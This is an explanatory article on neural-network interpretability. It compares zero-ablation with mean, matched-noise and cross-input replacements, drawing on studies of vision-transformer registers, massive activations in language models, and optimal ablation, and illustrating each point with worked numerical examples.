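# Mean, matched-noise and shuffled replacements as controls for zero-ablation in neural networks

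## What it means to ablate an activation

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a trained neural network does. A researcher overwrites the numbers that the part produces, lets the network finish its computation, and measures how much worse the result is. Many studies write in zeros, which is called zero-ablation. Zeros can do damage that has nothing to do with the information the part carried, so a bad score is hard to interpret. Three other replacements serve as controls: the average of the part's output over many inputs, random noise with the same average and spread, and the part's output for a different input. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tried all four replacements on a family of image models from Meta and found that only zeros did serious harm.

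### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way, and these change with the input. Here, "activation" means the vector h(x) at one place in the network for one input x.

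Most of the networks in question are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens and keep one vector for each. Each layer adds to a token's vector, so the vector is a running total of the layers' contributions so far. This total is called the residual stream. Overwriting the residual stream at a token erases every earlier contribution to that token's vector, while overwriting one layer's output removes only that layer's contribution.

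Each layer adds two outputs to each token's vector, one from attention and one from the MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. To compute attention, the network uses learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. Token i then receives the weighted sum of all the values.

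Before each of these steps the network rescales the vector by layer normalisation:

LN(z) = g · (z − m)/s + b

Here m and s are the average and standard deviation of the entries of the single vector z, and g and b are learned. The dataset mean μ, used below, is instead an average over many images. Some language models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that omits the centring and the learned bias b (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023, *The Hydra Effect*).

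### Patches, [CLS] and registers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies this design to images. It cuts the image into square patches, flattens the pixels of each patch into a list and maps the list to a vector with a learned linear projection. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token, since the tokens would otherwise contain no information about where their patches came from. It also places a [CLS] token before the patch tokens. This token starts from the same learned vector for every image and collects information through attention. A classifier uses its final state as a representation of the whole image.

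Register tokens were introduced later to fix a problem in large vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that around 2% of the patch tokens in these models had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers were mostly in background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. A linear classifier could tell aircraft models apart with 79.1% accuracy from one outlier token, against 17.1% from an ordinary patch token, but the outliers were worse for predicting the patch's position in the image (22.8% against 41.7%). Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was using redundant patches to store information about the whole image. They added registers to hold that information instead. Registers are learned vectors, the same for every image, which join the sequence at the start and are discarded at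 the end. Training with one register was enough to remove the outliers, but Darcet and colleagues kept four. *ViT-5* (2026), a recent redesign of the vision transformer, also includes four by default.

Two consequences of this design matter for ablation. A register starts out identical for every image, so any image-specific information in it comes from other tokens through attention. The network discards the registers at the end, so they can affect the output only through attention from the tokens it keeps.

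### Overwriting an activation

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of methods for working out what neural networks compute, describes ablation as removing or disabling elements of a system to see which are essential. In practice, researchers replace the activation's value, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the procedure. The network runs as usual up to the chosen place, where the researcher sets the activation to some value a instead of h(x), the value the network would have computed for input x. The network then computes every later step from whatever inputs that step now has, so the change can spread to all of them.

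In causal inference, this is an intervention, written do(H = a). It sets the activation to a, regardless of the steps before it. The researcher observes the total effect on the output, through all routes together. McGrath and colleagues distinguish this from the direct effect, which follows only the straight path from the altered component to the output, a path that registers lack.

The ablation gap puts a number on the change:

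Δ = P(ablated network) − P(intact network)

P is the researcher's chosen measure of performance. Damage makes the gap positive if P is a loss, where higher is worse, and negative if P is an accuracy. The choice of P also determines what counts as damage. Li and Janson measure the loss against the intact network's own predictions, so any change in output counts as damage, even one that corrects a mistake. Parodi and colleagues measure success on tasks. For classification, they train a linear probe, a single linear layer that reads labels from the network's frozen features, and measure its accuracy. In the small version of DINOv3, zeroing the registers reduced this accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, a gap of −36.6 percentage points (pp).

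Such a gap can misstate the value of what was removed, as an invented network small enough to check by hand shows. The network sorts photographs into dogs and cats, with equal numbers of each. One unit, h, outputs 9.9, 10 or 10.1, with no relation to the animal. Another unit, c, outputs +3 for a dog and −3 for a cat. The last unit adds the two and outputs "dog" if the sum is above 10 and "cat" otherwise. The network classifies every photograph correctly.

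The obvious way to remove h is to leave it out of the sum, which is the same as setting it to 0. The sum becomes 3 or −3, so the answer is always "cat" and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Removing c in the same way also gives 50%, because the answer then depends only on whether h is above 10. Both gaps are −50 pp, even though c holds all the information about the animal and h holds none. If the researcher sets h to 10 instead of 0, accuracy stays at 100%.

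The last unit needs a number from h, and any number it receives, including zero, acts as information about the input. No value means "nothing here" unless training has given it that meaning. A researcher could instead drop a register from a vision transformer, which can process a sequence of any length. But the attention weights must still sum to one, so the register's share would pass to the other tokens. In the small DINOv3, the registers together receive a large share, 29.1% of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer.

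Neuroscientists met the same difficulty much earlier in lesion studies, where they infer what a piece of brain tissue does from what an animal or patient can no longer do once it is damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this method on a simulated chip from 1970s and 1980s home computers, whose workings engineers know completely. They lesioned its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still draw its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games and 186 stopped exactly one. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the 186 transistors are specific to a game such as Donkey Kong, because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition.

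Jonas and Kording lesioned a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. Like an ablation, this substituted a value for the missing part, and forcing the transistors off might well have produced a different list of transistors.

### Four values to write in

To compare replacements it helps to split the activation into a constant part and a varying part:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

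The vector μ is the average of h(x) over a reference set of images. The remainder, δ(x), is the content, which differs from image to image and has an average of zero. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the content varies. Its diagonal, diag(Σ), contains the variance of each dimension, and its other entries show which dimensions tend to rise and fall together. In the small DINO models h(x) has 384 dimensions, so Σ contains 384 variances and tens of thousands of other entries.

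The four replacements for h(x) are then:

- Zero-ablation: 0, the vector of zeros.
- Mean-substitution: μ.
- Matched noise: μ + ε, where ε is a Gaussian sample, independent of x, with mean zero and variances diag(Σ).
- Cross-image shuffling: h(x′) = μ + δ(x′), the activation at the same place for another image x′.

None of these replacements keeps δ(x), and only zero-ablation also discards μ. In the invented network, h has a mean of 10, so zeroing it removed an offset that the last unit relied on. The mean of c is 0, so zeroing c is the same as replacing it with its mean, and the resulting damage was a fair measure of what c contributed.

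Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input x, and so keeps no information about it. Constants such as 0 and μ meet this condition. So does a real activation from an independently drawn input, and so does noise around μ if the sampling ignores x. Some studies of language models have instead added noise to h(x), which is only a partial ablation because the sum still contains h(x).

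"Total" refers to the one place that the researcher overwrites. The rest of the network still has information about the image. If someone replaced a register only after the third layer, attention in the fourth could write image-specific information back into it. Parodi and colleagues overwrite the registers after every layer so that no later layer starts from a restored one.

### Deletion and spoofing

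All four replacements discard the same content, but they can do different amounts of damage. Li and Janson explain this by dividing the harm into two kinds. Deletion is the harm from losing information about x that h(x) carried and the later layers needed. Spoofing is the harm from the false signal that the replacement introduces. This signal may lead the network to treat x as some other input x′, or it may contradict the information about x in the untouched parts of the network, which can make later activations incoherent, unlike any that occurred in training.

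Their example has two possible inputs, x and x′, and a classifier that depends on one component to tell them apart. The intact classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information is removed and the classifier responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured as the KL divergence from the original prediction, is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives the value belonging to x′ while the input is x, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component has lost the same information about x in both cases, so the extra loss comes from the value that replaced it.

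Li and Janson find the more familiar explanation for the trouble with zeros too coarse for the inside of a network. That explanation is that zeros are off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations the network produces on ordinary inputs. But the activations in a layer nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that has never occurred before. Many of these combinations are harmless because later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way. An ordinary activation can also do harm if it belongs to the wrong input. Being off-distribution is therefore a warning sign of spoofing, but spoofing can also occur with ordinary activations.

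The distinction between deletion and spoofing also explains how the controls work. Every total ablation deletes everything the activation held about x, so any difference in damage between two of them must come from spoofing. The least damaging total ablation therefore sets an upper limit on the harm from deletion. Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation.

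If zeroing a register lowers performance by 36.6 pp, replacing it with the mean, matched noise or another image's activation can help show how much of that drop comes from losing the register's content. If the later layers depend on the image-specific part δ(x), all three replacements should also lower performance, because none of them supplies it. If those layers depend only on having a register-like activation in that position, any of the three should preserve performance.

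## What a zero vector does inside a network

Researchers usually write zeros into an activation to remove that part of the network from the computation. Whether this works depends on the next operation. The output of an attention head is added to the residual stream, so zeroing it removes the head's contribution. If the zeros replace a token's whole residual-stream vector, they go into a layer normalisation, which usually turns them into a fixed nonzero vector, and the token still receives attention.

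### Zeroing a whole token

Suppose a researcher sets a token's residual-stream vector to zero between two layers. The next layer first normalises the vector with the formula LN(z) = g · (z − m)/s + b. For z = 0, the average m and the standard deviation s are both 0, so the fraction would be 0/0. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the variance before taking the square root. The fraction then comes to 0, which leaves only the learned bias:

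LN(0) = b

The layer multiplies this vector by its learned matrices to get the token's key and value:

k = W_K b and v = W_V b

Many models also add a learned constant to the key and to the value. Neither vector depends on the image or on which token the researcher zeroed. If a researcher zeroes four registers that normally have different keys and values, all four end up with the same key and the same value.

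The effect of zeroing a token's vector appears abruptly, not gradually, as the vector shrinks. Halving the vector halves both z − m and s, so the output of the normalisation stays the same, and even shrinking it to a hundredth of its length changes almost nothing. The output moves to b only when the vector is very close to zero.

Models with RMSNorm, which has no bias, behave a little differently. There the normalised vector is zero, and so are the key and the value if the model adds no constants to them. The token's score is then 0 for every query, but a score of 0 still earns a share of attention, because the softmax turns it into e⁰ = 1. If the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, token i receives the weight

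exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ))

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that adding a zero key and value to attention is equivalent to the existing variant softmax-off-by-one, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. The zeroed token contributes that 1 because its attention score is 0 and exp(0) = 1. It adds nothing to the weighted sum of values, but it still reduces every other token's share of attention.

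### A worked example with softmax

In an invented case with ten patches and one register, a query gives each patch a score of 0 and the register a score of ln 4, or about 1.39. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Each patch contributes 1 and the register contributes 4, so the total is 14 and the register gets 4/14 of the attention. This is close to the registers' combined share in the small DINOv3.

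Suppose zeroing the register moves its score to 0. The register then contributes 1 instead of 4, and the total falls to 11. The researcher could instead mask the register, setting its score to minus infinity so that it contributes nothing. Dropping the register from the sequence would have the same effect on the other tokens' attention.

| | Register's score | Register's weight | Each patch's weight | All patches together |
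|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | ln 4 | 28.6% | 7.1% | 71.4% |
| Zeroed | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Masked | −∞ | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |

Zeroing increases the patches' contribution by 27%, and masking increases it by 40%. Zeroing also replaces the register's value with the fixed vector v, which still makes up 9.1% of the mixture. These changes would occur even if the intact register had the same key and value for every image, and so held no content. Replacing such a register with its mean would leave the top row of the table unchanged.

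In a model with ordinary layer normalisation, the score after zeroing depends on how well the query matches the key computed from b, so it can be nonzero and even higher than before. If the score rose to ln 30, the register would receive 30/40 = 75% of the attention and each patch would receive 2.5%. The result can differ between queries, heads and layers, so a researcher cannot tell in advance whether a token will receive more or less attention after zeroing.

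### Zeroing the output of one head

An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Their outputs add up in the residual stream:

x_new = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

Setting h₂(x) to zero removes one term from the sum and leaves no token with an artificial key. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, note that this is equivalent to deleting the head, whereas mean-substitution is equivalent to replacing it with a constant vector.

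But deleting a head also deletes its average output, and the later layers were trained with that average present. García-Carrasco and colleagues show how much this can matter. They wanted to cut GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, down to the parts required for a single task, such as predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym (the O in CEO after "The Chief Executive Officer"). Starting at the last layer, they ablated one component at a time and permanently removed it if the model's predictions changed by less than a chosen threshold.

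García-Carrasco and colleagues could shrink the model by up to about 20% using zeros before accuracy dropped rapidly to zero. Using means, they shrank it by 33% and kept 100% validation accuracy. The smaller model kept all the MLPs but only two attention heads. When they let the procedure remove MLPs too, it produced a model 66% smaller with 83.6% accuracy. They think zeros are more likely to push later components off-distribution. The two versions did not necessarily remove the same heads, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. Still, the task did not require the varying part of most heads' outputs, and the zeros made those heads look more important than they were.

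### Massive activations

In some language models, zeroing as few as two numbers destroys performance. Sun and colleagues found that a few entries in these models' residual streams are far larger than the rest. They call these entries massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single number rather than a whole vector. A massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude.

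In LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta, the median magnitude of the vector's entries is about 0.2, while the two largest entries average 2,557 and −1,507. Massive activations occur in only two of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break. They also vary little across texts. The standard deviation of the largest entry across 100 texts was 141, or about 5.5% of its average, so μ makes up nearly all of these entries in h(x) = μ + δ(x).

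Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with zeros, and then with their averages, only in the layer where they first appear. The rest of the model ran normally. They measured average accuracy on five tests of reading and reasoning, and they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that spread its guesses evenly over 100 possible next tokens would have a perplexity of 100.

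| | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| set to the mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, intact | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to the mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 40%. The zeroed models did no better. Mean replacement removes the same variation between texts as zeroing, yet it did almost no damage. The collapse therefore came from losing a constant, not from losing information about the text.

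Normalisation may explain how so few numbers can have such an effect. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector. For a rough calculation, take a token with both of the large entries and assume the other 4,094 all have a magnitude of 0.2. The root mean square is then about 46, so the large entries become 55 and −32 after division, while the others shrink to 0.004. If the researcher zeroes the two large entries, the root mean square falls to 0.2 and the others become 1, about 230 times larger than before. Zeroing therefore replaces a normalised vector that was almost the same for every text with one made up entirely of entries that the normalisation had been suppressing.

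Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations have appeared, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them. The values of those tokens add nearly the same vector to every later token, much as a learned bias would. To test this account, they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, belonging to no token. Massive activations did not form in that model, but they did form when the extra key and value were both zero, as a zeroed token's are under RMSNorm without added constants. The model apparently needed a particular key and value as well as somewhere to put spare attention.

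Vision transformers can have massive activations too. When Sun and colleagues zeroed the two largest in a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, its accuracy on the ImageNet classification dataset fell significantly. Setting them to their means instead had a negligible effect. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations occur only in the third register, which also receives most of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer. But Sun and colleagues found none in the small DINOv2 without registers, so massive activations may not explain every case in which zeroing does harm.

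### Later tests on more models

Sun and colleagues based their conclusion about language models mainly on two versions of LLaMA2. In March 2025, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models and got a less uniform result. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
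|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacement with the mean was harmless in all of these models, but the effect of zeroing ranged from harmless to ruinous. GPT-2 and Phi-2 also showed almost no change after zeroing. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes the vulnerable models from the others. They noticed a weak tendency for zeroing to do more damage in models whose massive activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay nearly constant and fall sharply at the end. However, zeroing also ruined Gemma-7B, which does not fit this pattern.

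An entry can therefore be thousands of times larger than its neighbours without the model depending on it. Neither the size of an activation nor a result from another model shows how much zeroing that activation will harm the model.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these entries also make the output more stable. In their account, a very large entry moves a vector far from the thresholds at which later units switch on or off, so small changes to the input flip fewer units. To test this, they zeroed the four or six largest entries in three models and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random entries.

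| Model | Intact accuracy | Largest entries zeroed | Random entries zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 71.88% | 59.38% | 71.72% |
| Small GPT | 63.48% | 25.98% | 63.67% |
| Pythia 160M | 41.21% | 21.09% | 40.55% |

Fahradyan and colleagues also attacked the models with small input changes designed to alter their predictions. In the intact GPT, 59.38% of predictions survived the attack. The share was 57.30% after zeroing random entries and 1.95% after zeroing the largest ones. So zeroing the largest entries can do harm that ordinary accuracy does not measure.

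Zeroing four random entries shows that the damage does not come simply from having four zeros in the vector. However, this control does not match the size of the change, since replacing 0.2 with 0 hardly moves a vector and replacing 2,557 with 0 moves it a long way. Sun and colleagues' comparison with median-sized entries has the same limitation. Replacing the large entries with their mean values is more informative because it overwrites the same entries and keeps their size.

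### When the mean is close to zero

Zero is a fair replacement for an activation whose average is already zero, like unit c in the invented cat-and-dog network. Zero can also be an ordinary value for a unit with a higher average. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it may output exactly 0 on a large share of inputs. Zeroing such a unit can still remove information, but the later layers have often received a zero from it before.

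Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) directly compared zero-ablation and mean-ablation in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*. They looked for the units that seven language models use for grammar. They tested 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they used half the pairs to find the 1% of units that responded most differently to the two kinds of sentence. They then ablated those units and measured accuracy on the other half.

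Across phenomena, the damage from replacing activations with zeros correlated with the damage from replacing them with means at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Kryvosheieva and colleagues attribute the difference to the average activations, which were around 0.0001 or less in the five models but often clearly different from zero in GPT-2.

The average damage shows a less expected difference:

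| Units ablated | Accuracy lost with zeros | Accuracy lost with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Units selected for the phenomenon | 7.61 pp | 7.88 pp |
| Random units | 1.68 pp | 5.82 pp |

Here, replacing the random units with their mean did more damage than zeroing them, and it nearly erased the contrast between the random and selected units. In the five models with averages near zero, the mean is almost the same value as zero, so both replacements should do about the same damage. Most of the difference between the two replacements must therefore come from Gemma and GPT-2.

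One possible reason is that Kryvosheieva and colleagues define the mean as an average "over the activations of all units in all layers". If this is a single number for the whole model, writing it into a unit that normally stays near some other value could itself do harm. A single average would also make the high correlations less informative, because it can be close to zero while individual units are far from it. Mistral and members of the LLaMA family have near-zero averages, yet they collapse when their massive activations are set to zero. A researcher has to check the average at the exact place to be overwritten to know whether zero is a safe value there.

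### When training included zeros

Some networks are trained with dropout, a method that sets each unit to zero with a fixed probability and rescales the others, using a new random selection each time. The later layers learn to work with some of their inputs missing, so zeroing one of those units after training gives them a kind of input they were trained on.

The protection that dropout gives against zeros in individual entries does not automatically extend to a whole vector. With a dropout rate of 10%, the chance that all 384 entries of one token become zero together is 0.1 to the power of 384, so in practice the network never encounters a fully zeroed token during training. Training that randomly skips a whole layer's contribution is closer to ablating a layer, but it still leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. The protection depends on whether training produced zeros in the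 same place and on the same scale as the ablation.

### When the question is about complete removal

Zeros can also be defended without claiming that they are harmless. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads that become important when developers train a language model to reason at length. They zeroed groups of about five to ten heads and measured the effect on benchmarks such as AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. They asked what happens to performance if a group of heads is completely turned off, so removing the heads' average output along with the rest is part of the test.

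Park and colleagues also had a practical reason for using zeros instead of means. How well a mean works depends on the examples used to compute it, and reasoning problems vary widely in length, meaning and stage of the solution. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, they mean-ablated five "reasoning heads" and, separately, five heads from the base model's circuit. Each ablation lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the two groups. In their main experiment, which used zeros, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 for the reasoning heads and to 53.0 for the base-model heads.

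The two groups may carry about equally important information, and the gap under zeroing may come from their average outputs, so the better separation is not in itself a reason to trust zeros. When Park and colleagues zeroed a set of heads in the same model that they had identified with trivia questions, the score fell to 0 on all four benchmarks, three of them mathematics competitions and one a test of graduate-level science. Those heads may do something essential for every task, but a total collapse would also be expected if the zeros had broken the later computation, which gives some reason for caution. In the 7B version of the model, zeroing the corresponding heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 50.0.

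Park and colleagues describe zeroing as a deliberately aggressive test. They treat a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, and do not claim that it measures the heads' normal contribution. They leave replacements drawn from other inputs for future work.

Engineers who want to make a model smaller by deleting heads do need to know what happens when a head is removed completely. But even they don't have to replace its output with zeros. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that deleting one head from GPT-2 Small saves 196,608 parameters. Keeping the head's average output as a constant requires storing 768 numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream.

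## Replacing an activation with its mean

Replacing an activation with its mean μ removes the part that varies with the input, δ(x). Any damage must therefore come from losing δ(x) or from the network processing μ itself poorly.

### Computing the average

The researcher first runs the intact network on a reference set of N inputs, also called a calibration set, and records the activation at the chosen place each time. The estimated mean is

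μ̂ = (h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(x_N)) / N

The researcher then runs the network on the test inputs and writes μ̂ over the activation every time, whatever the input.

Each register needs a separate mean at each layer, so a model with four registers and 12 layers needs 48 means. A register's vector changes as each layer adds to it, so its mean after the third layer is the wrong replacement after the ninth. Parodi and colleagues therefore computed separate means for each layer, using 5,000 ImageNet images.

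In a language model, the researcher also has to decide whether to average each position in the text separately. Pooling the positions can mix very different activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry averages 2,557 on the first token, while a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.2. If a 100-token text had only one such outlier, that entry's pooled average would be about 26, which is roughly a hundredth of the right value for the first token and more than a hundred times too large for the others.

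Li and Janson average each position separately over 20,000 prompts. They don't overwrite the padding token at the start, because its activation is the same for every prompt and so contains no information about the input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of attention heads that take over when others fail, instead takes one average over all positions in 96 prompts. Pooling positions this way works for texts of any length, but it loses what is typical of each position. Registers avoid this problem because each one has the same place in the sequence for every image.

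### What the control tests

Mean-substitution tests whether later layers depend on the varying part of an activation when they still receive the constant part. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain that replacing an activation with its mean, or with its value for another input, deletes information that varies across the dataset and preserves what stays constant.

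They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from code, so its algorithm is known exactly. The model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the model uses it only for the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the connection's values with those from another string doesn't change the output. Replacing them with zeros erases the position information and changes the output. Using a separate average for each position would preserve the position information, but using one average over all positions would not.

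Whether this connection belongs to the algorithm depends on the replacement. Earlier researchers tested three automatic methods for finding the important connections on compiled models, and all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues noticed that the answer key listed the connections needed under zero-ablation, while the methods replaced activations with those from other inputs, or approximated doing so. When the answer key was based on the same kind of replacement, all three methods could identify the connections perfectly.

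Mean-substitution is useful as a control only if it can show damage. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the [CLS] token with its mean, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. This drop was inevitable because they also overwrote the token after the last layer, so the linear probe received the same vector for every image and had to give the same label each time. The result confirms that the procedure deletes the token's content, but not that it would detect a subtler dependence on a register.

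### Why the mean is the usual constant

Many constants would delete δ(x) equally well. The mean is a natural choice because it is the closest constant to the real activations in terms of expected squared error. For any constant a,

E‖h(x) − a‖² = E‖δ(x)‖² + ‖μ − a‖²

This follows from writing h(x) − a as δ(x) + (μ − a) and squaring. The cross term, 2δ(x)·(μ − a), averages to zero because δ(x) does. The first term on the right is the total variance of the activation, which does not depend on a. The second term is zero only when a = μ.

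The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with its mean gives an expected squared error of 141², or about 20,000. Replacing it with zero adds the squared mean, 2,557², for a total of about 6.6 million, roughly 330 times as much.

Being close to the real activation is useful only if it also keeps the network's output close to the original. Li and Janson show that it does when the later computation is linear in the activation, which means that the output has the form

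output = W(x)·a + b(x)

Replacing h(x) with a then changes the output by W(x)·(h(x) − a), because b(x) cancels. If W(x) is statistically independent of h(x), the mean also minimises the expected squared change in the output.

The mean may not be the best constant replacement if the activation is not independent of the multiplier the next layer applies to it. Suppose an activation is 2 for half the images, and the next layer multiplies it by 3. For the other half it is 6, and the next layer multiplies it by 1. Replacing the activation with its mean, 4, gives output errors of 6 and 2 and an average squared error of 20. The best constant is 2.4, with an average squared error of 7.2, because the next layer triples errors on the first half. Something similar can happen in attention, where the weight a token receives depends on the image and may be related to the value the token contributes.

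### When the average is not a real state

Attention weights, layer normalisation and ReLU units all make a network nonlinear. Li and Janson warn that in a nonlinear network the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute for the original activation. One reason is that the average of many real activations may be a vector that the network never produces.

An invented unit that outputs +3 for indoor photographs and −3 for outdoor ones, in equal numbers, has a mean of 0, although it never outputs 0. Suppose the next layer uses only the size of the output, which two ReLU units can compute:

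|h| = ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h)

The later layers use only the activation's size, which is 3 for every photograph, so they use no information about whether the scene is indoors. The mean is the constant closest to the real activations on average, with an expected squared error of 9. But replacing the activation with its mean changes the size from 3 to 0, which could ruin everything that depends on the size. Replacing the activation with +3 for every photograph would do no harm, even though the expected squared error is 18.

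Replacing an activation with its mean preserves a constant property only if the network represents that property by adding the same vector for every input. In the example, h had the same size for every input, but its mean had a different size. The mean also lacks the variance of real activations, which matched noise restores.

If mean-substitution does little damage, the later layers did not depend on the activation's content for that test. Heavy damage is harder to interpret, because the later layers may have depended on the content or may have been disrupted by an average that never occurs as a real activation.

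### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's solution is to search for the constant that harms the network least. Let M(X) be the intact network's output for a random input X, and let M(X, a) be its output with a written into the chosen place. The expected loss with a given constant is

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

They use the KL divergence for L, so the intact network has a loss of zero and g(a) is also the ablation gap. The optimal constant a* is the value that minimises g(a).

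The gap with a* is no larger than the gap with any other total ablation, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let A be the value that another total ablation writes in, whether fixed or random. Because A is independent of X, the expected loss is g(a) whenever A takes a particular value a. Averaging over the possible values gives

Δ = E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt

The inequality holds because g(A) is never below g(a*), so its average cannot be either. The proof requires A to be independent of X. A method that chooses a different value for each input might do better than every constant, but only by giving the network information about the input.

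The extra damage Δ − Δ_opt is spoofing, and it can be large even for the mean. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of choosing between two names, Δ_opt was 33% of the mean-substitution gap for the median component. Some spoofing may remain even with a*, because there may be no value that has a neutral effect on the later layers.

The guarantee applies only to the expected loss on the chosen inputs, so the optimal constant may not give the highest accuracy. It also applies only to the true minimum, which an optimiser may not find.

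Optimal ablation takes more computation than averaging. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the vector in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of inputs. They repeat this for each component and each task. For attention heads, they optimise the vector before the head's final matrix multiplication, so the result is always something the head could have written into the residual stream.

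Finding the best constants takes more computation when researchers ablate many components together, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated. Some search methods remove connections one at a time and test the network after each removal. Li and Janson consider it intractable to optimise the constants again for each test, so they use methods that learn the constants while choosing the connections.

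They also suggest an extension that would suit the indoor–outdoor unit. The researcher trains several constants instead of one and uses whichever gives the lowest loss for each input. If a few constants do as well as the real activations, the only information the later layers need from those activations is which group an input belongs to. This is no longer a total ablation, since the choice of constant depends on the input.

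### Choosing the reference data

The mean is taken over a set of inputs, and the choice of inputs determines what the ablation removes. In the invented cat-and-dog network, the mean of unit c is 0 only because the photographs include equal numbers of each animal. If the reference set contains only dogs, the mean is +3, and the network always outputs "dog" after the replacement. A researcher who also tests only on dogs will find 100% accuracy and may conclude that c does nothing.

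Language tasks allow finer distinctions. The two-name task is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name Mary. Researchers often compare these prompts with counterfactual ones that contain three different names, so that none occurs twice and there is no correct answer. A component might convey several facts about a prompt, and different replacements would remove different ones:

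| Replacement | The text is English | A name comes next | One name occurred twice | Which names occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| Mean over general text | kept | removed | removed | removed |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | kept | kept | removed | removed |
| Mean over the task's own prompts | kept | kept | kept | removed |

The table is idealised because it assumes that the network represents each fact by adding a fixed vector. Still, it shows why a component can be essential under one replacement and irrelevant under another. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero-ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean-ablation to those who want to take that as given.

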